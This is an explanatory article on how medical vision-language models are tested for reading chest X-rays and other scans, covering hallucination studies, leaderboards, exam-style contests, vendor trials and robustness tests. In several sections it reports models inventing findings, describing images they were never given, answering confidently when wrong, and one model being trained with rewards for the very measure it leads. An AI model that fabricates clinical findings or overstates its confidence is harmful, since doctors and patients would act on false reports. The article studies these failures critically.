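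The low rates for yes-or-no questions are also misleading. The correct answer was "yes" to 79 percent of them, so a model that always says yes would be wrong only 21 percent of the time. Gemini 3 Flash and LLaVA-NeXT had almost the same error rate. When Wang and Li gave "yes" and "no" cases equal weight, these two models scored 52.7 and 50.0 percent, while guessing would score 50. Wang and Li nevertheless recommend such questions as an easy first defence against hallucinations.

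### Types and severity of errors

Gemini, a language model, sorted the errors of the five models other than GPT-5.1 into eight types. The keyword search used for GPT-5.1 counted only invented and missed findings.

| Type | Errors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Invented finding | 22,560 | 50.3% |
| Missed finding | 13,542 | 30.2% |
| Wrong clinical inference | 2,921 | 6.5% |
| Severity overstated or understated | 1,888 | 4.2% |
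| Invented detail | 1,311 | 2.9% |
| Wrong side or place | 1,299 | 2.9% |
| Generic stock text | 1,218 | 2.7% |
| Self-contradiction | 149 | 0.3% |

Each error also received a grade. Grade 1 errors have no clinical impact, grade 2 errors would lead to unnecessary follow-up, and grade 3 errors would lead to the wrong treatment or a missed finding. The share of outputs containing a grade 3 error ranged from 36.4 to 80.2 percent across models.

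These grades deserve little trust. Two of the study's contributors, trained in clinical informatics, reviewed 210 of the outputs the judge had assessed. They found no errors in 38, but the judge reported errors in 34 of those. The judge also reported grade 3 errors in 32.8 percent of BiomedCLIP's outputs on normal films, whereas the keyword search found errors of any kind in only 7.6 percent. The keyword search agreed much better with the human reviewers.

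Wang and Li write that normal films have the most severe errors, with 51.9 percent at grade 3 compared with 27.4 to 43.8 percent for abnormal films. These figures are probably the share of errors that are severe. Gemini 3 Flash was the only model for which normal films had the highest share of outputs containing a severe error.

### Common and rare findings

The models tended to invent common findings and miss rare ones. They invented lung opacity in 29.6 percent of cases, effusion in 28.2 percent and an enlarged heart in 24.1 percent. They missed 79.8 percent of cases with a widened centre of the chest, 75.0 percent of fractures and 71.2 percent of pneumothoraces.

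A language prior would produce this pattern, as in the earlier example of the faint shadow, but so could the difficulty of seeing fractures and small pneumothoraces. An encoder without a language model also did poorly on fractures. The results for the rare findings come from only 18 films for fracture and 21 for pneumothorax.

### Length and voting

Outputs with errors averaged 1,297 characters, and those without averaged 402. Part of this difference arises because longer outputs contain more statements, any of which could be wrong. If each statement has an independent 10 percent chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.9³ = 27 percent for three statements and 1 − 0.9¹⁵ = 79 percent for fifteen.

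Output length also differs between requests. In random pairs of one output with an error and one without, the output with the error was longer 78 percent of the time across all requests, but 64.5 percent of the time among descriptions alone. Fifty percent would mean no relation between length and errors. Exceeding a length limit is therefore a weak sign that a report contains an error.

As a remedy, Wang and Li combined the six models' findings by voting. A system that reports every finding named by any of the models reports 32.9 percent of absent findings and misses 12.4 percent of present ones. When each model's vote was weighted by its record on that finding, the system reported only 5.0 percent of absent findings but missed 51.9 percent of present ones. The study highlights the 84.8 percent reduction in reported absent findings, which looks larger because it is measured against a baseline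 that hardly anyone would use.

The system best balanced missed and invented findings when it gave more weight to models whose stated confidence matched their accuracy. It then missed 35.8 percent of the findings, and half of those it reported were wrong. In some models, stated confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. Qwen2-VL's stated confidence was 100 percent for 89 percent of its outputs, and 73.6 percent of those outputs contained errors.

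### Phrases that the image does not support

In *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* (October 2026), Zou, Zhou and colleagues judged each phrase separately, because an error rate per report doesn't show a doctor which sentence to distrust. They call a phrase visually irrelevant if it contradicts the image or has too little support in it. In one of their examples, a model writes that there is no pleural effusion, while the radiologist reported small effusions on both sides. The model's statement that the ribs look intact counts as supported.

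The detector CLEAR uses MAIRA-2 to find the image region that a phrase refers to, blurs that region and asks the model being tested for a new answer. It then estimates the risk that the phrase is unsupported, based on whether the phrase remains in the new answer and how much the blur weakens the match between phrase and image. For MedGemma-4B on MIMIC-CXR, CLEAR gave an unsupported phrase a higher risk than a supported one 79.8 percent of the time, compared with 76.6 percent for the best rival method.

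Most of the method's errors involve negative or normal phrases, which appear in 79.6 percent of its false alarms and 87.4 percent of its misses. If a film shows no effusion, blurring the base of the lung doesn't create one, so the test can fail to distinguish a correct "no effusion" from a stock one.

In Zou and colleagues' work on MIMIC-CXR, perhaps seven in ten of the labelled phrases counted as unsupported. They don't publish a count, so this estimate comes from the area under the precision-recall curve, which roughly equals the share of unsupported phrases when a detector is guessing. Simple detectors that did little better than guessing scored 73 to 76 percent on this measure.

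That rate would be very high, but it may include true statements that the radiologist left out. Two language models labeled the phrases by comparing each text with the reference report or answer, and only phrases on which both agreed were counted. In a separate set of 200 phrases, the researchers changed the side, severity, negation or finding in half of them, and two clinicians checked the labels. CLEAR ranked the report phrases in that set about as well, at 80.1 percent, so its performance doesn't depend only on the automatic labels.

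### Comparisons with scans the model never received

Radiologists usually compare a film with the patient's earlier ones. Four of the five reference reports that Zou and colleagues print contain phrases such as "unchanged" or "similar to prior exam". A model trained to write such reports from the current film alone may write that an effusion has shrunk when the patient has no earlier X-ray.

Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar described this problem in 2022. They used language models to remove references to earlier scans from the reports in MIMIC-CXR, and retraining a report-writing system on the edited reports improved its scores. XrayGPT's developers later removed sentences with such references too.

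The problem also affects scoring. If the radiologist wrote "unchanged", a model that guesses the same word gets more credit for word overlap than one that describes only the current film. Zhang, Acosta and colleagues acknowledge in *Automated Chest X-ray Report Generation Remains Unsolved* (2025) that their reference reports contain comparisons that a model can't make without the earlier scans.

Newer models such as MAIRA-2 can take a patient's earlier film and report as input, but this makes copying possible. In *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared models with a baseline that repeats the patient's previous report word for word. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and MedGemma scored barely higher than this baseline. UniRG-CXR, the Microsoft model introduced in the paper, scored clearly higher, even where the disease had progressed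 or receded. It also scored higher with the earlier scan and report than without them. Its lowest scores were on patients' first visits, when there was no earlier report to copy.

### The ReXrank leaderboard

Developers now often compare report-generating models on ReXrank, a public leaderboard from Harvard Medical School. It uses the public collections MIMIC-CXR, IU-Xray, and CheXpert Plus, along with ReXGradient, a private set of 10,000 studies from 7,004 patients at 67 sites in the United States. Developers can't train on the ReXGradient reports because they are not public.

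As of early December 2026, XONE, from the Chinese company iFlytek's medical subsidiary, ranks first on all four sets for writing the findings section. On the private set, 新智元 gives these CRIMSON scores, where higher is better:

| Model | Developer | CRIMSON score |
|---|---|---|
| XONE | iFlytek | 0.485 |
| CARE-X | Microsoft | 0.438 |
| MAIRA-2 | Microsoft | 0.391 |

According to the promotional article, XONE is separate from the version that iFlytek runs in hospitals, so the ranking doesn't measure how well the hospital product works.

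An average score can hide poor results on abnormal films. In the leaderboard's 2025 competition, Zhang and colleagues compared 24 models on the private set. MAIRA-2 did best on normal films, with 92 percent of its reports free of significant errors. MedVersa did best on abnormal films, where 43 percent of its reports were free of significant errors and only 11.7 percent were free of errors that called for action. MoERad-IU had the highest average on RadCliQ, a measure that combines word overlap with extracted findings, but ranked 13th on abnormal films. All these models date from March 2025 or earlier.

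A model's rank also depends on the measure used. On IU-Xray, MAIRA-2 ranked third of 24 on FineRadScore, which uses a language model to grade the corrections a report needs, and second to last on GREEN. A gap that large may reflect a scoring fault, but the two measures agreed only moderately in general.

Developers can also train a model to score well on the measure. UniRG-CXR led the RadCliQ leaderboard in February 2026, and Liu and colleagues had rewarded it during training for high scores on RadCliQ's components. The reward also included CheXprompt, which uses GPT-4 to count errors in reports. By that count, 14.8 percent of UniRG-CXR's reports had four or more errors, compared with 32.3 percent for MedVersa and 43.5 percent for MedGemma. Scores on a measure used in training are weak evidence that a model reads images better. More convincingly, four radiologists who compared reports with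 the films gave UniRG-CXR the highest ratings and found the fewest errors in its reports.

Newer models may also have trained on reports similar to those in the private set. UniRG-CXR trained on a public collection of 160,000 studies that, like the private set, is called ReXGradient. If both sets come from the same hospitals, a model can learn how the radiologists there write without seeing any test report.

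### General and medical models

GPT-4V, a general model, did poorly on ReXrank, but newer general models may do better. In 2025, Kim and colleagues compared seven general and four medical models on tasks designed to expose hallucinations. The general models gave answers without hallucinations a median of about 77 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for the medical models. Most of these tasks use only text, so they test medical knowledge and reasoning but reveal little about whether a model invents findings on a scan. MedHEval, covered in a later section, tests this with images.

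### What the radiologist's report leaves out

All the automatic counts above treat the radiologist's report, or labels taken from it, as the truth. But a radiologist writes for the doctor who ordered the scan and may leave out an old rib fracture or a slightly enlarged heart. Suppose a film shows four abnormalities and the report mentions three. If a model correctly lists all four, the fourth is counted as invented and the model's precision is 75 percent. A model that has learned to leave out what radiologists tend to omit can score 100 percent.

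The radiologist may also have seen more images than the model. *HalluCXR* used only frontal films, but radiologists often have a side view too. Zou and colleagues print one report that describes small effusions "seen on the lateral chest radiograph" and another that describes them as easier to see from the side. A model given only the frontal film may miss such an effusion because the film hardly shows it.

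Radiologists also disagree with one another about the same film (see the next section), so a second radiologist's report wouldn't get a perfect score either. *RadRef* proposes a measure that needs no reference report. Radiologists can check the text directly against the film, as they did for UniRG-CXR, but four readers can't check 10,000 studies for each new model, and their ratings agreed only moderately, at 0.54.

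## Comparisons with radiologists and studies in clinical use

When each scan has one established diagnosis, researchers can score models and radiologists against it without needing a written report as the reference. This comparison measures how well a model recognizes disease. In a hospital, however, a radiologist would normally check the model's draft report before anyone acted on it, so researchers also have to study what radiologists do with the drafts. Much of the evidence on that comes from the companies that develop the software.

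### Fifty hard cases

The CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India runs a contest called RadLE. Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues presented the first version in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* in September 2025. Radiologists and trainees at several institutions submitted cases, and two experienced radiologists chose 50: 24 CT images, 13 MRI images and 13 X-rays. Each case had to be complex and have a single, unambiguous diagnosis that could be made from the image alone. A reverse image search found no copies in public datasets, which makes it less likely that the models had trained on these images.

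Four board-certified radiologists, four trainees and five models each named one diagnosis per image. An exact match earned one point and a partly correct answer half a point. The researchers ran each model three times in August 2025, using the ordinary web interface with reasoning mode on.

| Reader | Accuracy | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 83% | 75–90% |
| Trainees | 45% | 39–52% |
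| GPT-5 | 30% | 20–42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 19–39% |
| OpenAI o3 | 23% | 14–33% |
| Grok-4 | 12% | 6–19% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1% | 0–3% |

The gap between the radiologists and the models is far too large to be due to chance. GPT-5 did best on MRI, where it scored 45 percent and the radiologists scored 98 percent. Changing GPT-5's reasoning effort made little difference to its accuracy.

The models were instructed to give only a diagnosis, without stating any uncertainty. A model therefore had to guess when it had little evidence, and the scores don't show whether it would have expressed more confidence in its correct answers than in its wrong ones.

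The radiologists also worked under unusual conditions. They had one image and no patient history, whereas they normally scroll through a whole CT scan and know why the doctor ordered it. The comparison was fair in that everyone had the same information, but it tested only part of a radiologist's job.

### Did Gemini 3 Pro overtake the trainees?

Two months later the lab repeated the test with a new model. Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, reported a score of 51 percent for a single run in Google's web interface. Three runs through the programming interface, with more reasoning, scored 29.5, 26 and 30 out of 50, an average of 57 percent.

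The comparison with the trainees depends on their score of 45 percent, which doesn't fit the breakdown in the original study. According to that breakdown, the trainees scored 57 percent on CT, 58 percent on MRI and 53 percent on X-rays. Weighted by the number of cases, this gives

(24 × 57 + 13 × 58 + 13 × 53) / 50 = 56.2 percent

The same calculation for GPT-5 gives 30.3 percent, which matches its published total. The trainees' scores by body system also average about 55 percent. If the breakdown is right and the total is wrong, Gemini 3 Pro scored below the trainees in the web interface and about level with them through the programming interface. (This check appears in neither publication.)

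The best model score on the same 50 cases, with the same prompt, rose from 30 percent to between 51 and 57 percent in about three months. This improvement over earlier models doesn't depend on the comparison with trainees.

In one case, GPT-5 missed an acute appendicitis. Its reasoning went back and forth between Crohn's disease and a bowel that had folded into itself before settling on the latter. Gemini 3 Pro correctly located the appendix, described a swollen, fluid-filled tube with inflamed fat around it, and ruled out several similar conditions. Datta and colleagues regard this as an early sign of structured reasoning. But models have also written detailed descriptions of images they were never given, so a convincing explanation is weak evidence unless someone checks it against the scan.

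### Points for admitting uncertainty

The second version of the exam, from mid-2026, has 200 cases and compares 16 models with a panel of radiologists, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. The models had to rate their confidence from 0 to 4 and could answer "I don't know". A correct answer with high confidence earned full points, a wrong one lost the same number, and "I don't know" scored zero.

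The maximum was 2,000 points for 200 cases, so a case was worth at most 10 points. If a model always answers with full confidence and is right with probability p, its expected score per case is

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

Answering raises a model's expected score only if the probability that its answer is correct, p, is greater than one half. A fully confident answer gains 10 points if it is right and loses 10 if it is wrong, while "I don't know" scores 0. If a model can diagnose four of ten cases and answers all ten with full confidence, it scores 40 − 60 = −20. If it answers only those four and says it doesn't know the other six, it scores 40 with the same number of correct diagnoses.

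The radiologists scored 988.7 points. Claude Fable 5 was the highest-scoring model, with 758. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model, almost as accurate as the radiologists, but it scored lower than Claude because the scoring also took confidence into account. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was best at recognizing which cases to hand over to a person. The open-weight models and those trained for medicine attempted nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with high confidence.

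Models that behave very differently can get the same total score. If a model gives all its answers with full confidence, it can reach 760 points with 138 right and 62 wrong answers, or with 76 right answers, no wrong ones and 124 cases declined. The first model would be 69 percent accurate and make many dangerous mistakes, while the second would leave most of the work to radiologists.

The ranking also depends on the penalty. If a confident error lost a model 20 points instead of 10, the model would need to be right more than two thirds of the time to benefit from answering. No single penalty suits every disease, because the harm from a wrong diagnosis depends on the treatment that follows and what the patient actually has.

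Anthropic and Google have since released successors to Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The CRASH Lab plans to keep adding new models to the test.

### What hard cases leave out

Datta and colleagues deliberately biased their first set towards difficult cases. This leaves room to distinguish good readers from very good ones, but the scores can't be applied to a normal day's work. Suppose one scan in 20 is as hard as those in the exam. A model that reads 30 percent of the hard scans and 95 percent of the others correctly would be right on

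0.05 × 30 + 0.95 × 95 = 91.8 percent

of all scans. Another model might read 60 percent of the hard scans and 85 percent of the others correctly. It would score twice as high on the exam, but its overall accuracy would be only 83.8 percent.

The number of healthy patients matters too. Imagine a model that detects a disease in 90 percent of the patients who have it and wrongly reports it in 10 percent of those who don't. If half the patients in a test have the disease, 90 percent of the model's positive reports are correct. If only 2 percent have it, as might happen in a clinic, the share of correct positive reports is

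(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1) = 16 percent

The model is the same in both settings. A test made up entirely of abnormal scans would not reveal this problem, because it includes no healthy patients for a model to wrongly diagnose with disease.

### Harrison.ai's mock examinations

Harrison.ai tested its X-ray model, Harrison.Rad 1.5, on imitations of an exam that British radiologists take for the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists (FRCR). The real exam papers are not public, so the company built its own from cases it had not used for training. The results below are the company's own, from the *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* of July 2026.

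One imitation exam follows the "rapid reporting" format, which the Royal College retired in 2025. It has 30 X-rays, about half of them normal. The model must say whether each X-ray is normal and, if it isn't, identify the findings. It needs 27 correct answers to pass. The newer "short case" format has 25 X-rays, all abnormal, and the model must describe each one. A language model marks each description out of 5, for a maximum of 125.

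| Model | Average short-case score | Short-case papers passed (of 16) | Rapid-reporting papers passed (of 70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrison.Rad 1.5+ | 74.8 | 62.5% | 15.7% |
| Harrison.Rad 1.5 | 63.5 | 50% | 24.3% |
| Harrison.Rad 1 | 60.7 | 50% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.6 | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 36.9 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 23.6 | 0% | 0% |
| MedGemma-27B | 21.7 | 0% | 0% |

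The "+" version is a larger system in which Harrison.Rad 1.5 can work with the company's other models. Its score therefore doesn't measure what a single vision-language model can do.

The launch announcement, *Harrison.ai releases Harrison.Rad 1.5* (2026), says that of the AI models evaluated, only Harrison.Rad 1.5 passes a mock examination. According to the technical report, however, the model passed only 8 of the 16 short-case papers, the same number as its predecessor, and its average score of 63.5 was below the average pass mark of 73.2.

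Harrison.ai estimated the pass marks with the Angoff method, in which judges predict how a barely competent candidate would do on each question. Its own radiologists spot-checked the marks and arrived at a lower standard, about 50 percent of the points. Harrison.Rad 1.5's average would just pass by that standard, so the result depends heavily on a pass mark that the company set.

Pass rates also exaggerate differences between models, and a model that passes no papers may still report most films correctly. If a model has an 85 percent chance of reporting each film correctly, independently of the others, it passes a rapid-reporting paper 32 percent of the time. At 75 percent, it passes 4 percent of the time. These figures come from the binomial distribution, not from the company.

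Harrison.ai's settings put some rivals at a disadvantage. It ran GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off and limited Claude Opus 4.7 to 100 tokens per answer, compared with 300 for its own model. A hundred tokens is roughly 75 words, which could be too few for a film with several abnormalities. The short-case results are therefore a poor guide to how well the commercial models can read X-rays.

Harrison.ai's own systems ranked differently in the two formats. The "+" version did better than Harrison.Rad 1.5 when every film was abnormal and worse when half were normal. The company attributes this to the "+" version's tendency to write detailed descriptions, which loses marks on normal films. With so few papers, the reversal could be chance, but the "+" version also did worse on 1,053 separate questions about whether a film was normal, answering 78.3 percent correctly compared with 82.8 percent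 for Harrison.Rad 1.5.

The form of the question matters even more for MedGemma-27B. On 13,390 multiple-choice questions about diagnoses, it scored 79.3 percent, close to Harrison.Rad 1.5's 82.0 percent. When the models had to describe the findings themselves, MedGemma earned about a third as many marks as Harrison.Rad 1.5. Short answers may explain part of this gap. For a pelvis with a destructive bone lesion, the smaller MedGemma-4B wrote only "Pelvic asymmetry". The multiple-choice options may also contain clues, as they probably did on ReXVQA, where a model given no images outscored radiologists.

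Real board exams have a similar weakness. On a Japanese radiology board exam, OpenAI's o3 answered 67 percent of the questions correctly from the text alone and 72 percent with the images, according to AuntMinnie's *LLMs perform well on Japanese radiology board exam*. The images significantly improved the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5, but not those of o3 or the other models. So a high exam score can show that a model knows a lot of radiology without showing that it can read scans.

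*ClinEdge* (2026), a benchmark of unusual real cases, has experts read the model's written reasoning and fail a correct choice if the model reached it by misreading the image. For open questions, the experts also judge whether the answer would be acceptable care for that patient. This is a stricter test than only matching answers, although the written reasoning may not be how the model arrived at its choice.

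### Radiologists grade the drafts

Exams test diagnosis, but a radiologist who uses drafting software needs a whole report. In 2025, Mass General Brigham (a Boston hospital group) and the American College of Radiology had radiologists grade reports for 117 cases during the college's annual meeting. The 113 participants made 2,840 evaluations without knowing who or what had written each report, according to AuntMinnie's *Harrison.ai highlights AI challenge results*.

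Radiologists found Harrison.Rad 1's drafts clinically acceptable in 65.4 percent of evaluations and other radiologists' reports in 79.6 percent. The second figure may be more surprising, because it means that radiologists judged their peers' reports unacceptable about a fifth of the time.

The result is less precise than the 2,840 evaluations suggest, because they covered only 117 cases. Each case received about 24 evaluations on average, so one unusually bad draft would have lowered the score many times over. The effective sample size is closer to 117 than to 2,840.

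Harrison.ai also summarizes a study by Hong (2026) in the *American Journal of Roentgenology*, with readers at Stanford, Mass General Brigham and Seoul National University Hospital. Every reader preferred Harrison.Rad 1 to the other models, choosing it between 39.2 and 66.5 percent of the time. It also had the lowest rate of hallucinations:

| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Harrison.Rad 1 | 5.7% |
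| Gemini 2.5 | 10.8% |
| MAIRA-2 | 19.3% |
| MedRAX | 53.8% |

These rates are much lower than most of those in *HalluCXR*, but that study used other models and films and also counted missed findings.

A preference is harder to interpret than an error count. Readers can prefer a draft because it is complete and well organized, even if it gets the most important finding wrong and another draft gets it right. None of these ratings show what happens when a busy radiologist has to correct the draft and sign it.

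### Radiologists working with drafts

The company Aidoc studied First Read, its software for drafting reports on CT scans and chest X-rays. Specialist radiologists reviewed more than 20,000 cases without knowing which reports had started from an AI draft, according to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026). The reviewers counted discrepancies likely to be clinically important.

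| Type of scan | Without drafts | With drafts | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT | 4.4% | 2.4% | 45% |
| Chest X-ray | 4.8% | 3.3% | 31% |

In absolute terms, that is 20 fewer discrepancies per 1,000 CT reports and 15 fewer per 1,000 X-ray reports. These are preliminary results from the company that makes the product, but the blinding is a strength, since it meant reviewers could not favour the drafts simply because they knew about them.

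Blinding the reviewers doesn't make the two groups of reports comparable, though. If the radiologists who used the drafts were more careful, or used them mainly for simple scans, the discrepancy rate would be lower even if the drafts had no effect. Assigning cases at random to be read with or without a draft would deal with both problems. Having the same radiologists work both ways would deal only with the first.

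*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), a company statement from November, reports a pilot study in which showing radiologists a draft report cut their reporting time by 49 percent (interval 43 to 54 percent). In a separate internal test on 14 types of urgent or important findings, the drafts included an average of 63 percent of the abnormalities that a radiologist working alone had missed.

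The 63 percent is an upper limit on how many of those misses the drafts could correct, since a radiologist may delete a correct sentence. It also leaves out the harm that drafts can do. Suppose a set of scans contains 1,000 abnormalities, and a radiologist working alone finds 900. The draft contains 63 of the 100 missed ones, and the radiologist accepts them all. If the radiologist also trusts the draft when it omits something, and therefore misses 63 of the 900 abnormalities that were not a problem before, the benefit is gone. That would take a loss of only 7 percent. (The numbers other than the 63 percent are invented for the example.)

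The time saved could also have two explanations. A draft can spare the radiologist much of the typing and dictating without any loss of care, but the radiologist may also be looking at the scan less closely. To distinguish the two, researchers could insert known errors into some of the drafts and count how many the radiologists correct.

Regular use of AI may also gradually weaken doctors' skills. A 2025 Polish observational study, reported by The Decoder, followed doctors who regularly used AI during colonoscopies. When they worked without it, their detection rate for precancerous growths was 22.4 percent, compared with 28.4 percent before they started using AI. Colonoscopy is a different task from reading scans, the software was of a different kind, and other things may have changed over time. Still, a radiologist who loses practice at reading scans unaided would also become worse at catching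 mistakes in a draft report.

### Errors that nobody detects

Reviewers miss some errors, so a discrepancy rate is lower than the true error rate. If e is the share of reports with an important error and d is the share of those errors that reviewers detect, the observed rate is

r = e × d

If reviewers detected 60 percent of the errors in ordinary CT reports, Aidoc's observed rate of 4.4 percent would correspond to a true rate of 4.4 / 0.6 = 7.3 percent. If they detected the same share in reports that started from a draft, the true rate there would be 4 percent, and the relative reduction would still be 45 percent.

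But d may not be the same for both. A draft can mention every organ in fluent sentences, which may make an omission harder to notice. If reviewers detected only 33 percent of the errors in these reports, the true rate would be 2.4 / 0.33 = 7.3 percent, and the drafts would have prevented no errors. Nothing suggests that detection fell that far, but the calculation shows that peer review can't measure errors that the reviewers also miss.

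Researchers could estimate the true rate more accurately with evidence that doesn't depend on another reading of the same scan, such as a biopsy, an operation or a later scan. Collecting this evidence takes months or years, and patients who look healthy often have no follow-up. If both the model and the radiologist missed a finding, it may be discovered only when the patient becomes ill, if at all.

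Incident reports have the same limitation. Harrison.ai states that it has processed more than 16 million studies in over 20 countries with no reported serious incidents or safety recalls. The statement covers the company's software in general, not its unapproved drafting product. Even one harmful miss in every 10,000 studies would harm about 1,600 patients, but a miss is recorded only if somebody discovers it, connects it to the software and reports it. The absence of reports rules out an obvious, frequent failure, but not a rare one that looks like an ordinary oversight by a doctor.

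### Regulatory status

In the United States, a company needs authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to market software that interprets scans. Harrison.ai states that its drafting software is for investigational use only and that the FDA has neither cleared nor approved it. Imaging Technology News also describes Aidoc's First Read as investigational as of November 30, 2026.

Both companies have an FDA breakthrough designation for drafting software, which gives a developer closer contact with the agency and priority in its review. In June, Reuter (2026) reported in *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* that Aidoc's designation covers a feature that drafts chest X-ray reports spanning more than 100 possible findings. A designation does not permit a company to sell the product, and according to Harrison.ai, only 16 percent of devices with this status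 have received marketing authorization.

Harrison.ai released a newer model, Harrison.Rad 2, for research in November 2026, so the exam results above are from an older version. The company states that neither Harrison.Rad 1 nor 1.5 is cleared for clinical use in any country.

Some commercial products also draft reports, but use separate AI models to read the scan. HOPPR's Presto takes findings from models that a radiology practice has chosen and puts them into the radiologist's usual template, according to Imaging Technology News' *HOPPR Launches Presto to Help Simplify Draft Reporting in Radiology Workflows* (2026). A wrong finding in the draft may therefore come from one of those models rather than from the software that writes the text.

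Europe has gone further for one narrow task. In September 2026 the company Vara received a certificate that allows its software to issue reports on normal breast screening exams in 32 European countries without direct review by a radiologist, according to Blake (2026), in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*. Such a report needs little more than a reliable decision that the exam is normal, so the certificate isn't evidence that a vision-language model can safely describe an abnormal scan. Without a radiologist's direct review, a missed cancer would be found mainly through later screening or symptoms.

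## Tests with altered images and misleading text

Patients move during scans, image files arrive with an edge cut off, and doctors sometimes include a wrong guess about the diagnosis when they request a reading. None of this should change the diagnosis as long as the finding is still visible. Researchers test this by slightly altering an image or its accompanying text and checking whether the model's answer stays the same. Most of these tests imitate accidents, but some use changes designed to cause a wrong answer.

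A stable answer means little without accuracy. A model that calls every scan normal would pass any test of stability.

### Noise, motion and cropping

In *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts*, Cheng, Ong and colleagues (2025) tested models on brain MRI scans, chest X-rays and OCT scans (cross-sections of the retina), using 200 images of each type, half of them normal. They added five kinds of distortion: noise, motion, uneven brightness, cropping and rotation. Weak distortions left the images readable, while strong ones were meant to make a diagnosis impossible. The models included GPT-4o, two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and MedGemma, and most now have successors.

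On the original images, average accuracy was 64.5 percent for MRI, 60.2 percent for OCT and 60.4 percent for X-rays. Weak distortions lowered these averages by a relative 3.3, 9.1 and 10.5 percent. If both sets of averages cover the same models, accuracy on X-rays fell to about 54 percent. Guessing would score 50 percent, so the models lost more than half of their lead over guessing on X-rays.

Some distortions raised accuracy. Cropping the MRI scans improved one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 13.3 percent, to 73.9 percent, and uneven brightness improved GPT-4o by 8.9 percent. The models didn't necessarily read these scans better, because if a model calls too many scans normal, anything that makes it report disease more often can raise its score. On X-rays, the Claude models detected more of the diseased cases after weak distortion, but their overall accuracy fell. Cheng and colleagues suspect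 that the models mistook the distortions for disease.

When MedGemma had to reason step by step about chest X-rays, adding weak motion to the images also increased how often its conclusion contradicted its reasoning, from 20.4 percent of cases to 42.7 percent.

The models rarely pointed out that a strongly distorted image was unreadable, doing so on average for 19.4 percent of MRI scans, 12.8 percent of OCT scans and 11.5 percent of X-rays. The older version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 94.5 percent of MRI scans with strong noise but none with strong rotation. It is doubtful that a rotated scan counts as unreadable, though, since a person could turn it back. The required answer format also affected how often models flagged images. The newer Claude version flagged 62.9 percent of MRI scans with one kind of distortion when it could answer freely, but 5.1 percent when it had to fill in a fixed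 structure. Strict formats had a similar effect on GPT-5.2 when images were missing.

### The Nature Medicine stress tests

*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, combined several kinds of change in its tests of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2. *Nature Medicine* published a later version in June 2026 as *Evaluating the robustness and readiness of large frontier models in health AI applications*. The figures here come from the September 2025 preprint.

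In the first test, the researchers removed the images from multiple-choice questions linked to two medical journals. GPT-5's score fell from 80.9 to 67.6 percent on the NEJM questions, but only from 86.6 to 82.9 percent on the JAMA questions, many of which can be answered from the text alone. For the next three tests, the researchers selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed required the image. Many consist of little more than "What is the diagnosis?" and five options. In a fifth test, they replaced the image in each of 40 questions with one that fitted a different option.

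| Accuracy in percent | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 | o4-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With image | 66.3 | 67.4 | 61.7 | 58.9 | 46.3 |
| With image, options reordered | 70.9 | 70.3 | 64.0 | 55.4 | 46.9 |
| With image, all wrong options replaced | 90.9 | 92.6 | 89.1 | 85.1 | 84.0 |
| No image | 37.7 | 37.1 | 37.7 | 33.7 | 3.4 |
| No image, options reordered | 32.0 | 33.1 | 31.4 | 33.7 | 0.6 |
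| No image, all wrong options replaced | 20.0 | 17.1 | 20.0 | 17.1 | 2.3 |
| 40 questions, original image | 83.3 | 80.8 | 76.7 | 71.7 | 36.7 |
| 40 questions, image fitting another option | 51.7 | 47.5 | 52.5 | 37.5 | 41.7 |

Four of the models scored above the 20 percent expected from guessing, so they could answer some of these questions without the image. GPT-4o mostly declined to answer. When the researchers replaced the wrong options with unrelated ones from other questions, accuracy without the image fell to the level of guessing. Either the original options must have contained a clue, or the models recognized the set from training. Gu and colleagues call the fall a sign of brittleness, but even an excellent doctor could only guess without an image, a history or a clue.

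When GPT-5 was given the image, the same replacement raised its accuracy from 66.3 to 90.9 percent. So a multiple-choice score depends heavily on how similar the wrong options are to the right one, and a high score may only mean that the wrong ones were easy to rule out.

The evidence on option order is weaker. Without the image, GPT-5 answered 66 of the 175 questions correctly in the original order and 56 after reordering, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With the image, its score rose by eight questions after reordering, which the researchers attribute partly to random variation. They also write that, without the image, reordering lowered accuracy for all models, but o4-mini's score did not change.

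Another variant replaced one wrong option with "Unknown". Without the image, GPT-5's accuracy rose by about 5 points, while o3's fell. The researchers conclude that the models treated "Unknown" as a weak option to rule out instead of a way to decline to answer. A model that guessed at random but never picked "Unknown" would also gain 5 points, because it would choose among four options instead of five. GPT-5's gain therefore fits their explanation but doesn't require sophisticated elimination.

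The fifth test is the hardest to interpret. According to the preprint, the new image makes a formerly wrong option the right answer. GPT-5 scored 51.7 percent. If the score counts the new answer as correct, GPT-5 followed the new image about half the time, well above guessing. But the later version appears to define accuracy as choosing the original answer. That would mean GPT-5 kept an answer that was now wrong about half the time, and a larger fall in the score would have been better. GPT-5's answers to two questions printed in full in the preprint, each with three replacement images, fit the first reading better. It gave the new right answer in four of the six cases and kept the original in one. The researchers also acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to read.

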